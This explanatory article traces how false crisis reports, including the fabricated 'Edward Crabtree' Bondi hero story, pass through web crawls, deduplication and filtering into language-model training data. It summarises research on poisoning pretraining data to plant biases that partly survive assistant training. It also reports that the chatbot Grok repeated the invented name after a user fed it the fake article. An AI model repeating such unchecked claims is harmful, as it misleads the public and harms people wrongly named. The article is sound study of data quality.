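# How false reports from fast-moving crises enter AI training data and model beliefs

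## From a false report to a model's training data: the terms and the route

In the first hours of an attack, a disaster or a war, news sites publish claims before anyone has had time to check them, and some prove false. An editor may then remove the article from the site ("unpublishing") or change its substance without telling readers (a "stealth edit"). Either way, the claim disappears from the site, but copies can remain in web archives, on sites that republish other people's news, in encyclopedias, and in the huge collections of web pages that companies use to train large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The claim can therefore reach a model months after its publisher dropped it, and the model can pass it on to people who never saw the article.

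A false crisis report is a fabricated or mistaken factual claim that someone publishes while an event is still unfolding. How much such reports shape language models' answers is hard to summarize, because a report has to pass through many people and programs before it can affect an answer. Much of the public evidence also doesn't separate what a model learned in training from what an assistant read on the web just before it replied.

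In an invented example, a ferry called the *Maren Lund* sinks outside a harbour one evening. Within an hour, a local news site reports that a bomb sank it. Two days later, investigators establish that a faulty bow door let the water in, and the site deletes its story.

### From web page to released model

Training starts with a web crawl, in which a program fetches millions of pages and stores each one as it stood at that moment. The best-known crawl is Common Crawl, a public collection that has been running since 2007. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024), which describes building an open training corpus (the body of text on which a model trains), explains that many developers use Common Crawl because crawling at that scale is expensive. Common Crawl keeps the raw pages in WARC files, the standard format of web archives, which include the full page code and a record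 of the request. If the crawler fetches the local news site's story on the first evening, the false report of a bomb goes into the file and stays there unless whoever maintains the crawl removes it.

Developers usually treat the next steps as trade secrets. The fullest public description concerns Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the training data and code along with the models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, began with 104 Common Crawl collections, the last from the end of 2024. A text extractor stripped out page code and kept the prose. Rule-based filters, none of which checked whether statements were true, then removed pages on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, documents that were too short or too long, documents with too many symbols or too much repeated text, and anything not in English.

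The Olmo team next removed repeated documents, a step called deduplication. They deleted exact copies by comparing hashes, short fingerprints computed from each text. They then grouped near-identical documents, kept only the most recently crawled one in each group, and finally cut long passages that recurred across the collection. By this point, the collection had shrunk from 252.6 billion documents to 9.7 billion. A quality filter, in this case a small classifier, then scored the remaining text by how closely it resembled good explanatory answers and assistant conversations. The team dropped low-scoring text and repeated the highest-scoring text up to seven times.

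Developers deduplicate differently, and the differences affect what happens to a withdrawn report. Penedo and colleagues kept a randomly chosen copy from each group of near-duplicates, while the Olmo team kept the newest. Penedo and colleagues also deduplicated each crawl separately, after finding that deduplicating across all their crawls at once left them with worse text from the older ones. Under that rule, a page that stays online through three crawls can enter the corpus three times. Under the Olmo rule, a lightly corrected article may displace its own earlier version, even if the correction was unannounced. The Olmo rule doesn't help with a deleted page, which has no later version to replace it.

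Then comes pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model receives text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so as to reduce a penalty:

penalty = −log P(actual next token | all the tokens before it)

Suppose the text runs "What sank the *Maren Lund* was a" and the next word is "bomb". A model that gave "bomb" a probability of 0.02 incurs a penalty of 3.9 (in natural logarithms); at a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.7. The penalty depends only on the probability the model gave to the word in the text, whether or not the text is true. Training on each such passage adjusts the model's weights to make "bomb" more likely, and training on each later article about the bow door makes it less likely again.

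This stage produces a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Olmo 3 was pretrained on nearly six trillion tokens, then trained much more briefly on selected material rich in mathematics, code and question-answering. Its assistant training then used example conversations, pairs of better and worse replies, and practice on tasks with checkable answers. Such training mostly teaches a model a manner of answering, but it can also change how much of what the base model learned still appears in conversation, and which parts.

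A developer then releases the model with a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training text contains little or nothing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September 2026, gives a cutoff of June 2026. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 for the previous model, Claude Fable 5. A false report from March 2026 could therefore be missing from Claude Fable 5's training data but present in Claude Fable 5.1's. False reports from the last weeks before a cutoff are a greater problem, because their corrections may not appear until after it.

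A model can favour the old version of a text even when its cutoff falls well after the correction and its training data includes the corrected version. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) distinguished the cutoff that a developer reports from the effective cutoff, which is the date of the version of a source that the model predicts best. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured how well various models predicted each version. The RedPajama models had trained on a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, yet they predicted the mid-2019 versions best. This was because more than 80 per cent of the Wikipedia documents in their training data were versions from before 2023, most of which came from web crawls.

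Commercial developers describe the same steps in much less detail. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists Common Crawl and pages that the company's own crawler gathered between about March 2013 and May 2026, and mentions quality filtering, deduplication and safety filtering. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists Common Crawl and the company's own crawl from March 2024 to July 2026. An outsider could not tell from either document whether a given article was included. EU law requires these summaries. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, an ongoing assessment from Trinity College Dublin, had located 80 of them and found none for another 46 models that seemed to need one. It graded the OpenAI and Anthropic summaries D+ for usefulness. For now, people can follow a document through the whole route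 only in an open model.

### A chain of conditions

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, have put the first part of the route into a formula. They studied people who plant text in the comment sections of other people's websites, and broke the chance that a planted text enters a corpus into factors:

P(included) = P(page accepts the text) × P(crawl and extraction capture it | accepted) × P(filters keep it | captured)

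For comments, the product was 0.13 per cent, but that figure does not apply to news. A comment is about forty words on a page about something else, and most pages have no comment section. A false crisis report is usually the main text of its page, and its publisher put it there willingly. However, a false report may stay up unchanged for only hours, while a comment can remain for years.

The form of the argument does carry over. For the bomb on the *Maren Lund* to come out of a model, the following must all happen:

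1. A site publishes the claim.
2. Other sites copy it, or the original stays up long enough to need no copies.
3. A crawler fetches one of these pages before its owner removes it.
4. The filters keep the page.
5. The claim occurs often enough in training to shift the weights, against whatever the corrections contribute.
6. The model still expresses the claim after assistant training.

A copy that a crawler doesn't reach in time, or that fails a filter, is permanently excluded, but other copies can still enter the corpus. If a crawler reaches any one copy in time with probability 0.2, and the filters keep a fetched page with probability 0.05 (both numbers are made up), a single article has a 1 per cent chance of entering. If 300 sites carry the story and their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one copy enters is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. Deleting the original would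 leave 299 copies and barely change that chance.

Identical texts tend to pass or fail the same filters together, so their chances of survival are not independent and the true figure is lower. Deduplication helps only to a limited extent because it keeps one copy of each text by design. It reduces how often a claim appears but has little effect on whether it appears at all. It also misses news stories that reword the report and encyclopedia entries that cite it.

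Conditions 5 and 6 concern the claim itself rather than any particular copy of it. Separate experiments address how much repetition in training is enough. The evidence is mixed on whether a planted idea survives assistant training. Graf and colleagues trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. With one token in a thousand planted, their largest model, at 1.3 billion parameters (weights), preferred the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After assistant training, the gap was 2.6 points. The smallest model kept much more of its bias. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), however, reports that models consistently leaned towards the planted answer after assistant training, in both factual and product comparisons. Standing preferences between two familiar names may also behave differently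 from a claim about a single event, for which the corpus holds only a few days' worth of articles.

### One wrong answer, three origins

Someone asks an assistant, "What sank the *Maren Lund*?" It answers, "A bomb." There are at least three ways it could have got there.

The model may have memorised the deleted article. A model has memorised a training text if it can reproduce it verbatim or nearly so. The usual test is to give the model the opening of a passage from its training data and see whether it produces the rest. Researchers commonly use 50 tokens of opening and 50 of continuation, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026). *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) calls an exact match under this procedure discoverable memorisation. In the ferry case, a model that had memorised the article would mention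 the bomb when reciting it, but the same model might well answer "the bow door" to a question that did not trigger the recitation.

A match does not by itself prove that a model trained on a passage. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that capable models also reproduce passages they never trained on when they can copy the text from the prompt. Researchers can control for this by running the same test on comparable passages from outside the training data and counting only the difference between the results. Even if there is no match, the model may still have learned what the passage claims. *FictionalQA* (2025) notes that models very often learn a fact without memorising any document that contains it.

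The second possibility is a model belief, which is a stable tendency to treat a claim as true across wordings, tasks and challenges. (The term implies nothing about inner experience.) A model with this belief still answers "bomb" when the question is reworded or asked in another language. It includes the *Maren Lund* in a list of terrorist attacks at sea, and it keeps saying it was a bomb when the user objects. In the experiments in *Layer of Truth* (2025), repeated false statements moved probability from the right answer to the wrong one, rather than just making the model less sure.

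The answer may also come from outside the training data. Many assistants use retrieval, meaning they fetch web pages or other documents while answering. If a search turns up a surviving copy of the bomb story, the assistant can repeat it even though its model finished training before the ferry sank. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its instructions to Claude Opus 5, which the software developer Simon Willison has quoted on his weblog. The instructions describe an export-control dispute later than the model's training data and add that the model knows of these events "only from this notice". Text of this kind is available to the model only during the conversation and does not change its weights.

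Switching off search and asking again in a fresh conversation rules out retrieval as the source of the answer. If the answer is still "bomb", rewording the question and changing the task will show whether it reflects a belief or recited text. A model with no information about the *Maren Lund* may also simply guess, and a bomb is a plausible guess for a ferry in the news. Asking about a ferry that never existed gives some idea of how often that happens. These checks are worth doing because the errors need different repairs. A site owner can fix a retrieval error in an afternoon by taking down the page, but a belief in the weights will remain, even after every copy on the web is gone, until someone retrains or edits the model.

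### Fabrication, honest error and old news

Wrong reports also differ in how they originate. Suppose that on the night of the sinking an anonymous account posts a forged statement in which a militant group claims responsibility. This is fabrication, because the author knows the statement is false. The author may well want it copied, so it tends to appear alongside throwaway sites, identical posts, and names from earlier hoaxes. A developer who can identify those sources can exclude them and lose little of value.

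The bomb story was an honest early error. A harbour official heard a bang and told a reporter, who printed it. Excluding the source would be a poor remedy, since the same site probably carried the best account of the bow door two days later. A quality filter would be unlikely to remove the story, because it is competent prose from an established newsroom. The corpus should include the correction, linked to the article it corrects. If the article is silently deleted instead, there is no correction to link.

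The last case is a report that is accurate when published but later goes out of date. "Eleven people have died," the site wrote at midnight, when rescuers had counted eleven dead. By the end of the week the count was 63. First casualty figures nearly always go out of date like this, as do maps of a front line and lists of the missing. The midnight article is misleading only without its date, and that is how it will enter a model's training data if the extractor drops the dateline along with the menus. Filtering the article out would destroy an accurate record of what rescuers knew at midnight, and it contains no error to correct. Its date needs to stay attached to the text all the way into training.

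## How false crisis reports are published, copied and quietly withdrawn

On the evening of 14 December 2025, two gunmen attacked a Hanukkah gathering at Bondi Beach in Sydney and killed 15 people. A bystander, Ahmed al Ahmed, wrestled the gun from one of them, and someone filmed it. Within about three hours, posts on X were sharing an article that credited "Edward Crabtree", a man who does not exist. Fact-checkers in several countries debunked the story over the next two days, so its spread is unusually easy to trace.

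### The invented hero

Police put the start of the attack at 6.40 pm. According to Indicator's *How the Crabtree conspiracy played out on X's Community Notes*, al Ahmed disarmed the gunman at about 6.45 and the footage was on X an hour later. By about 11 pm the television network 7News had named al Ahmed, and experts had called the site behind the Crabtree story a fake. But the false article was on X by 9.46 pm, according to Startup Daily's *How AI played a central role in spreading misinformation* (2025), a republished report from the Australian news site Crikey. For perhaps an hour, people looking for the man's name could find a detailed but false answer.

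The article, bylined "Rebecca Chen", a supposed senior crime reporter, purported to be an exclusive hospital-bed interview with Crabtree, described as a 43-year-old IT professional. Atkinson (2025), in *Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity*, checked it against police statements and the video. The article dated the attack to 2.47 pm on Saturday, more than a day before it happened. It described Crabtree pinning the gunman to the ground, but the footage shows the gunman walking away. It also said the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, visited Crabtree in hospital "on Sunday morning", hours before the shooting began (Net FM, *The sick trick played on the world hours after Bondi shooting*). Albanese did visit a hospital two days after the attack, but he went to see al Ahmed.

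The site called itself The Daily and used the address thedailyaus.world, close to that of a real youth news outlet, The Daily Aus. Schenk (2025), in *FAKE Site Said IT Professional 'Edward Crabtree' Disarmed Bondi Beach Shooter*, found that someone had registered the address anonymously on the day of the attack through a privacy service in Iceland. The service told Information Age, an Australian technology publication, that it could not access the registrant's contact details. Most links on the site were dead or led to a single story about a carbon emissions target. Schenk also found that the pictures beside the "related stories" changed at random whenever he reloaded the page. Marie-Laure Mathot of the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, whose findings appear in EBU Spotlight's *The Bondi Beach terror attack*, saw the same happen to Rebecca Chen's portrait. Crikey ran the article through two AI-text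 detectors, and both rated it as probably machine-written. Such detectors make mistakes, but the changing photographs also suggest that the article was machine-written.

Nearly all of these clues lie outside the article's text. A person who clicks around the site will find the dead links and the changing faces, but a text extractor would remove them and keep several paragraphs of fluent news prose with a named reporter and a quotation from the prime minister. The impossible times would remain in the extracted text, but a filter could detect them only by comparing them with the time of the attack.

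The false name spread quickly on social media. Full Fact's *Man who tackled Bondi Beach suspect misidentified online* records one X post with more than 2,000 reposts, and DW's *Fake news spreads after Bondi Beach shooting* (2025) records another with more than 80,000 views. Indicator searched the database of Community Notes, the short corrections that X users write and rate, and found 358 about al Ahmed or Crabtree from 14 to 16 December. On the day of the attack, more than 11 per cent of all the notes users wrote were about al Ahmed. Many of the people sharing the false name were already disputing that a Muslim immigrant could have been the hero, and the name suited their argument.

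Grok, the chatbot built into X, then repeated the story in public replies to users who tagged it. Startup Daily puts Grok's first reply about Crabtree at 12.25 am on Monday, five minutes after Nathan Ruser of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute posted on X that the story was AI-generated disinformation. According to Information Age, Grok correctly named al Ahmed when one user asked for the hero's real name. A second user then gave it the contents of the fake article, and Grok credited Crabtree, adding the prime minister's visit and a possible medal for bravery. Over the next hour or so it gave Crabtree's name to several people, then began offering both names, then described the Crabtree story as fake news from a newly created website. At 4 am it was still occasionally naming Crabtree. Information Age also found the name in a reply to someone asking about a children's book.

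Grok must have received the name as text during the conversation, because the attack was only hours old and could not have been in its weights. Either a user pasted the name in or, as Net FM's account suggests, Grok cited the article itself. The case is therefore evidence of how chatbots handle new material, but not of what a model trained in 2026 would have learned about Bondi. Startup Daily also doubts that Grok's replies spread widely, because most of the people who tagged it seemed to want support for something they already believed.

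None of the fact-checks records whether the page was later taken down, but copies exist. Schenk linked to archived versions of the article and the domain record. Gridinsoft's *Thedailyaus.world Website Review* (2025) includes a picture of the site that the security company's automated scanner stored on the day of the attack. It is unclear whether the owner ever rewrote the article. The Daily Aus, whose name the site borrowed, wrote in its warning, *Fake Daily Aus website spreads Bondi attack disinformation*, that the article "initially called him" Edward Crabtree, which may mean the text changed later. EBU Spotlight also gives two headlines for the page, one about a "Bondi Hero" and one about a "Bondi Local", but one of them may have been the title in the browser tab.

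### Why the first hours fill with false claims

Interest in an event peaks long before anyone can verify much about it. Going by the times Indicator reported, people had been watching the Bondi footage for about three hours before a broadcaster named the man in it. Researchers use the term "data void" for a topic with so few reliable pages that unreliable ones dominate. In the Australian Financial Review's *The 5 fake Bondi attack stories spread by AI and social media* (2025), Anne Kruger, who studies misinformation at the University of Queensland, explains that whatever is available fills the gap, and that the first information is often very poor. Ruser adds that making something up is quicker than waiting for a reliable source to report it.

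Text generation tools have made this work even faster. It took the Crikey reporter five minutes to get a commercial chatbot to pick a news event, write a contradictory account and build a news site around it. This demonstration doesn't tell us how many people are making such sites.

Much of the false reporting that night involved no forged material. Within minutes of the first shots, people posted about further attacks in the nearby suburbs of Dover Heights and Double Bay. Another Hanukkah event, in Dover Heights, went into lockdown, and the police had to announce that they had no reports of any incident there. Other users found the Facebook page of a Sydney man named Naveed Akram, who shares his name with one of the alleged gunmen, and spread his photograph as the attacker's. According to the Australian Financial Review, India-based accounts promoted the claim heavily and some traditional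 outlets, including CBS News, repeated it.

Careful reporters made smaller mistakes. The BBC, in the passage that Schenk quotes, called al Ahmed a fruit shop owner, as did DW and EBU Spotlight. Atkinson, relying on the *Sydney Morning Herald*, says he owned a tobacco shop. *Fake quotes fuel Bondi Beach attack disinformation*, by the Australian news agency AAP, says that the fruit shop came from an early report and that he owns a convenience store. Several of the pages that correct his name therefore get his business wrong. Errors this small can easily remain uncorrected permanently because nobody has much reason to check them.

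### How one report becomes many

News organisations republish each other's reports by agreement, a practice known as syndication. A news agency, for example, sells its reports to subscribers, who print them under their own mastheads. SpaceDaily and The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, both ran AFP's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* (2025) under the same headline. The radio station Net FM's article on Crabtree comes from the television broadcaster 9News. These reports were sound, but mistaken ones can spread through the same agreements. The agency can send out a correction, but every subscriber then has to apply it.

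Other copies come from people and programs with no agreement. In *Fake Hero, Wrong Suspect*, an article for the *Sydney Morning Herald*, Swan (2025) quotes the journalist Ben Collins, who wrote on Bluesky that AI agents and "slop aggregation sites" had picked up the invented hero. Collins may well be right, but he names no site in the quotation. When Schenk searched Google News for Crabtree's name together with "Bondi", he found only fact-checks, stories that mentioned al Ahmed, and a report about Grok's mistake. Google News doesn't index every scraper, so the search isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the false article was copied mostly on social media and much less on news sites.

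Some of this copying is automatic. A scraping program has stored the full text of Swan's own article on a public page, with the newspaper's subscription prompts run into the first sentence and a summary added on top. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, also holds the full text of the Australian Financial Review's piece. If either newspaper corrected its article, somebody would have to notice and update these copies separately.

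Many of the posts that Full Fact and Atkinson examined showed a screenshot of the fake article instead of linking to it. A screenshot survives the deletion of the page, and it hides the suspicious address and the dead links. A crawler that collects only text will miss the words in the image, but it can collect what people typed beside it. One Facebook user repeated the article's claim in text, writing that the hero "is actually named Edward Crabtree* not Ahmed".

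Retelling also mixes true and false details. The X post with 80,000 views described Crabtree as a father of two and a local fruit shop owner, attaching the invented name to the early press description of al Ahmed. Swan gives the fictional man's age as 47, but the fake article gave it as 43. AAP examined another fake article, which drew on the press's honest mistake to invent a quotation from al Ahmed saying that he wanted to go back to work and that "People still need fruit". Deduplication would probably miss retellings this loose.

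A developer who blocks an English article will also miss its Spanish translation, which counts as a new document. The Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es reviewed the claim in Spanish within a day, and EBU Spotlight lists checks of Bondi rumours by German, Austrian, Belgian and Spanish broadcasters.

A claim can also move from a social network to the open web. The day after the attack, a site in the Russian Pravda network published an article smearing a survivor, based on an AI-generated picture of him having red paint put on his face. *Racist and antisemitic false information spreads online following Bondi Beach terrorism attack*, an Australian investigation republished by the New Zealand broadcaster RNZ, describes the article.

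Chatbots also repeat false reports in new wording. Startup Daily describes a user who replied to a viral post about al Ahmed by insisting that the hero was Crabtree, then tagged Grok and asked who Edward Crabtree was. Grok replied with a confident paragraph, which the user could treat as confirmation. Its answers never link to a source and seldom name one, so a later reader of that paragraph cannot trace the claim to a site that was a few hours old. The post that prompted Grok's first Crabtree answer has since disappeared, but the answer survives in news reports.

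Even a good fact-check repeats the claim it refutes, sometimes in a form that could mislead if separated from the rest of the page. Maldita.es' *El hombre que interceptó a uno de los atacantes de Bondi Beach* (2025) prints the false sentence on its own line, with the verdict in a separate label. Net FM's article opens by explaining that people had falsely identified the hero, but a few lines later it says the fake site interviewed "Crabtree about his actions that day", with no warning in that sentence. A model that trains on the whole article is trained on both the claim and its refutation. If an extractor drops the labels, or a deduplication step cuts the text around the quotation, the claim may remain without the refutation.

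### Correcting, rewriting and removing

An editor who learns that an article is wrong can leave it up and add a note, change the text at the same address, or take the page down. Schenk's fact-check is a simple example of the first option. It ends with a list of updates. The single entry, timed to the second, records that he added the detail about the shuffling pictures, so anyone who finds an earlier copy can work out what it lacks.

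News sites routinely rewrite their reports during a crisis, and much of this rewriting is harmless. After the Bondi attack, Full Fact reported that 27 people went to hospital, Startup Daily that 29 were injured, and Information Age that 42 went to hospital. Each number may have been the best available at the time. A site that replaces 29 with 42 as the evening goes on does what readers expect of live coverage. But if the same site replaces one man's name with another's and leaves no note, the change looks the same to readers, and only someone with an older copy will know it happened.

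In *Verba Volant, Scripta Volant* (2022), Guo and colleagues tracked about 411,000 articles from major US news outlets over six months and found that 7.5 per cent had at least one headline change, ranging from small edits to complete rewrites. This figure doesn't measure error, because editors also change headlines to attract readers or keep up with events, and it excludes changes to the body of an article. By one count, fewer than 5 per cent of changed articles carried an explicit note of the change. Many of the rest will have needed no note, so this figure doesn't measure concealment either, but it does mean that the absence of a note is weak evidence that an article is unchanged.

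Publishers can remove an article openly or silently. AAP FactCheck, the Australian news agency's fact-checking desk, took down one of its own articles, which was not about a crisis, and left a notice in its place. The desk explained that the article "contained a central flaw" and that it had removed the article under its corrections policy. Many publishers offer less than this, but the notice does not identify the flaw, so a reader with a copy of the original can learn that it is unreliable but not which part is wrong.

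### What a silent deletion leaves behind

The choice between these options affects what a model later trains on. Suppose 30 other sites copied the story of the bomb on the *Maren Lund*, the invented ferry, and none of them ever revisits it. If the first publisher deletes its article without notice, a crawler that arrives the following month finds 30 copies of the bomb story and nothing at the original address. No document records that the publisher withdrew the claim. Articles about the bow door may exist, but they need not mention the earlier report, so the corpus can end up with two competing explanations and no text that relates them.

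If a false report has been copied 30 times and its publisher corrects the original instead of silently deleting it, a crawler finds the 30 copies and one page that states both the error and what was later found. A short correction leaves most of the article unchanged, so deduplication will probably group the corrected page with the copies. Olmo 3 keeps the newest page in a group, so the corrected version replaces all 30 copies if the crawler fetched it last. FineWeb keeps one page at random, which gives the corrected version a 1 in 31 chance. If the publisher had silently deleted the original, the page kept would be an uncorrected copy under either rule.

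A correction on a single page is therefore weak protection by itself, and it works better when others repeat it. The Crabtree story, a lurid fabrication about a man millions had watched on video, drew about a dozen fact-checks in several languages, all linking the false name to the true one. An ordinary early error, such as the wrong cause or street in a local disaster, gets no such attention, and the publisher's own note may be the only text that connects the mistake with the facts.

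Publishers still have good reasons to take some pages down. While a false article stays online, readers and chatbots can keep finding it, and the Naveed Akram who had nothing to do with the attack has good reason to want his photograph removed. A publisher can delete the article and still keep a record of the error by leaving two sentences at the same address: "We removed this report on 16 December. It blamed a bomb for the sinking of the *Maren Lund*; investigators found that a faulty bow door let in the water." If the article misidentified a man, the notice can describe the error without repeating his name.

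## How web crawls and archives keep withdrawn pages

A notice at the original address only helps with crawlers that arrive after the deletion. A crawler that came on the first evening has already stored the bomb story, and when it returns, it adds a second record without changing the first. Outsiders can study this best in Common Crawl because its files and much of its procedure are public. Common Crawl's *About* page says the archive holds more than 10 petabytes. It cites a Mozilla Foundation study of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023, which found that at least 64 per cent were trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl.

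### How Common Crawl chooses and stores a page

Common Crawl fetches only a small part of the web, choosing pages for each monthly crawl from a database of addresses. Sebastian Nagel, one of its engineers, explained the procedure in a reply to Thrush (2022) in the mailing-list thread *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*. New addresses come from the previous crawl, from a small side crawl that runs just before the main one, and from sitemaps, the lists of pages that sites publish for search engines. Each site has a quota based on its harmonic centrality, a measure of how few links separate it from the rest of the web. An address drops out of the database if no sign of it appears for 13 months.

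The software then scores every address, starting from a score for the page itself. It adds a little for each day since the last fetch, or more if it has never fetched the page. It subtracts a little for each day since it last found a link to the page, and a set amount if the page was missing or unchanged at the last visit. It selects the highest-scoring addresses until it reaches the site's quota. According to Common Crawl (2026), the crawler also learns how often each page changes and returns less and less often to pages that stay the same. Most news stories stop changing within days, so the crawler may fetch a story while it is new and not return to collect a correction that the editor adds a month later.

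The crawler, CCBot, requests each page and stores what the site's server sends. It doesn't run scripts, the small programs that a browser executes after a page arrives. If a site uses a script to load its correction banner or the newest entries of a live blog, the stored copy will lack them. CCBot also cuts files off at about five megabytes (one megabyte before March 2025).

Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that CCBot collected 2.14 billion pages between 7 and 20 August, 0.7 billion of them from addresses it had never visited. The raw pages fill 100,000 WARC files, and Common Crawl publishes a second set of files with only the plain text. It also publishes an index. According to the documentation of ccrawl, a tool for searching the archive, the index gives the WARC file that holds the page at each address, the position in the file where the page starts,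 and its length. This helps people who want particular pages, but a developer who wants everything can download the files and read them straight through without the index.

Developers then make their own corpora from these files. According to a table in the *Common Crawl Visibility Checker*, Google built C4 from a single 2019 crawl, RedPajama v2 draws on 84 crawls, and FineWeb draws on at least 96 and is still adding new ones. Each corpus contains its own copy of the text.

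### The chance of catching a short-lived article

The following calculation is an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose a crawler fetches an address at random moments, on average r times a day, and the page is live for L days. In a very short interval dt, the chance that no fetch happens is 1 − r·dt. Multiplying these chances together over the L days gives exp(−rL), so

P(captured) = 1 − exp(−rL)

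A crawler that fetches each page once every 30 days on average has a 3.3 per cent chance of capturing a page that is live for one day. If the publisher deletes the page after six hours, the chance is 0.8 per cent. If twenty independent copies are each live for one day, the chance that the crawler captures at least one is 1 − exp(−20/30), or about 49 per cent.

In this formula, the chance of capture depends only on the total time online, so twenty copies that last a day each have the same combined chance as one copy that lasts twenty days. A single forgotten copy that stays online for 60 days has an 86 per cent chance of capture, far more than the twenty short-lived copies combined.

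Several of the assumptions are wrong for Common Crawl, which fetches in bursts. Common Crawl's *Blog* dates the July 2026 crawl to 7–25 July, and the next one began on 7 August, so neither could have captured a page that was online only on 30 July. CCBot can also fetch only addresses that are already on its list, so an article that appears in the middle of a crawl will usually have to wait for the next one. For a story that disappears within a day, 3.3 per cent is therefore probably too high. The headline may be more likely to be captured than the story, because it often appears with a sentence of summary on the site's front page, and CCBot fetches high-scoring pages like the front page of a well-connected news site in almost every crawl.

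Capture rates also differ greatly between pages. Site owner Suganthan Mohanadasan found 42 of the site's 97 pages in the July 2026 crawl, according to results published by Search Engine Journal. One article appeared in only one of the last twelve crawls. At a rate of one capture a year, a page that was live for a day would have a 0.3 per cent chance of being captured.

Common Crawl probably captures even fewer pages from a brand-new site. The address of the fake Daily Aus site was registered on the day of the Bondi attack, so few sites can have linked to it, and its crawl quota would have been tiny. A sitemap would not have helped much, because Common Crawl takes links from sitemaps only for "important" domains, according to a mailing-list discussion, *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?* An established newspaper that repeats a hoax is therefore more likely than the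 hoaxer to get it into the monthly crawl.

The twenty copies are also not independent if they all belong to one newspaper chain, which probably sets the same crawler rules on all its sites. The chance that a crawl captures at least one copy is then lower than 49 per cent.

### News crawls, company crawlers and the Wayback Machine

Other crawlers are much faster. For its separate *News Crawl* dataset, Common Crawl follows the feeds and sitemaps of news sites and releases new files daily. If a crawler checks a news site every six hours on average (r = 4), the formula gives a 98 per cent chance that it captures an article that is live for one day. Facebook trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, partly on English articles from the news crawl. FineWeb and the Olmo 3 corpus start from the monthly crawls instead, and commercial developers rarely specify which Common Crawl collections they use.

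OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge in their training summaries that they also run their own crawlers. Outsiders don't know how often these crawlers visit news sites, or whether either company discards a stored page when the site deletes it. Any estimate based on Common Crawl alone could therefore be much too low for these companies' models.

The Wayback Machine, run by the nonprofit Internet Archive, is the best-known web archive. It stores dated snapshots that anyone can look up by address, so readers can compare versions of a page and catch a stealth edit. Its role in training is less clear than Common Crawl's. In 2023 the *Washington Post* found the Wayback Machine's address among the sources of C4, so some archived pages have reached a training corpus, perhaps because CCBot followed links to them. This doesn't show that developers copy the Wayback Machine in bulk. Deck and Tameez report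 in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* (2026) that no news publisher had confirmed to them that an AI company had taken its articles this way.

Many publishers are blocking the Internet Archive as a precaution. The *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and USA Today Co. had started by January 2026. By May, Deck and Tameez had counted more than 340 local news sites in the United States doing the same. Many of these sites belong to five of the country's seven largest local news owners, according to a passage quoted on Techdirt's *internet archive* page. heise online's *Fighting AI training* reports that European media are blocking the Archive too.

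Blocking the Wayback Machine does more harm than good when a report has been withdrawn. It leaves the copies in Common Crawl or a company's own collection untouched, and it makes it harder for fact-checkers to establish what a local paper first printed on the night of a flood. Local papers are often the only ones that covered the event.

### What happens when a publisher asks for removal

Deleting an article doesn't alter the files that Common Crawl has already written, so a publisher who wants the stored copy removed has to ask Common Crawl.

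In *The Company Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers*, Reisner (2025) investigated for *The Atlantic* what happened after publishers asked Common Crawl to remove their articles. PPC Land, a news site for marketers, describes the findings in detail. The *New York Times* requested removal in July 2023, and that November its spokesperson said that Common Crawl had complied. The Danish Rights Alliance, a publishers' group, made its request in July 2024. In December, Common Crawl's lawyer told the alliance that about half of its members' content was gone. Other publishers were told that removal was 50, then 70, then 80 per cent complete. However, Reisner found large quantities of these publishers' articles still in the archive, and the storage system's records showed no changes to content files since 2016.

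Reisner also tried the search page on Common Crawl's website, which is the only way for a non-technical person to check what is in the archive. A search for nytimes.com returned "no captures" for every crawl from 2013 to 2022, although most of those crawls contain *Times* articles. Searches for more than 1,000 other domains gave the same false result for several crawls. At least one publisher had used the search page and concluded that its articles were gone.

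Common Crawl's director replied in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025) on the day the investigation appeared. Skrenta denied that the organisation had lied and wrote that it could not edit WARC files after publication "without breaking their integrity". Instead, it leaves the affected addresses out of later crawls and blocks access to them through its public search tools and indexes. According to Skrenta, a "no captures" result reflects how Common Crawl generates its indexes, not what it stores.

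The two sides disagree about honesty but largely agree on the technical question. After a removal request, looking up the article's address returns nothing, but the article remains in the files, so a developer who downloads them in bulk still receives it.

Skrenta and Reisner also seem to describe the same behaviour when they argue about paywalls. Many news sites send the whole article and rely on a script to hide it from people who haven't paid. CCBot doesn't run scripts, so it stores the full text. Reisner can therefore be right that the archive contains millions of paywalled articles, even though CCBot doesn't log in to any site, as Skrenta says.

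Common Crawl could remove a page by writing a new file without it and publishing a new index to match. The main obstacle is the amount of work. Nagel explained that the software scatters a site's pages pseudorandomly across the files, so removing a newspaper with 10,000 pages in one crawl could mean rewriting almost 10,000 files, and repeating that work for every other crawl. A single withdrawn article occupies one WARC file per crawl, and the average file in the August 2026 crawl was a little under a gigabyte. Removing individual false reports would therefore take far less work than removing whole domains, which is what the publishers have requested on copyright grounds.

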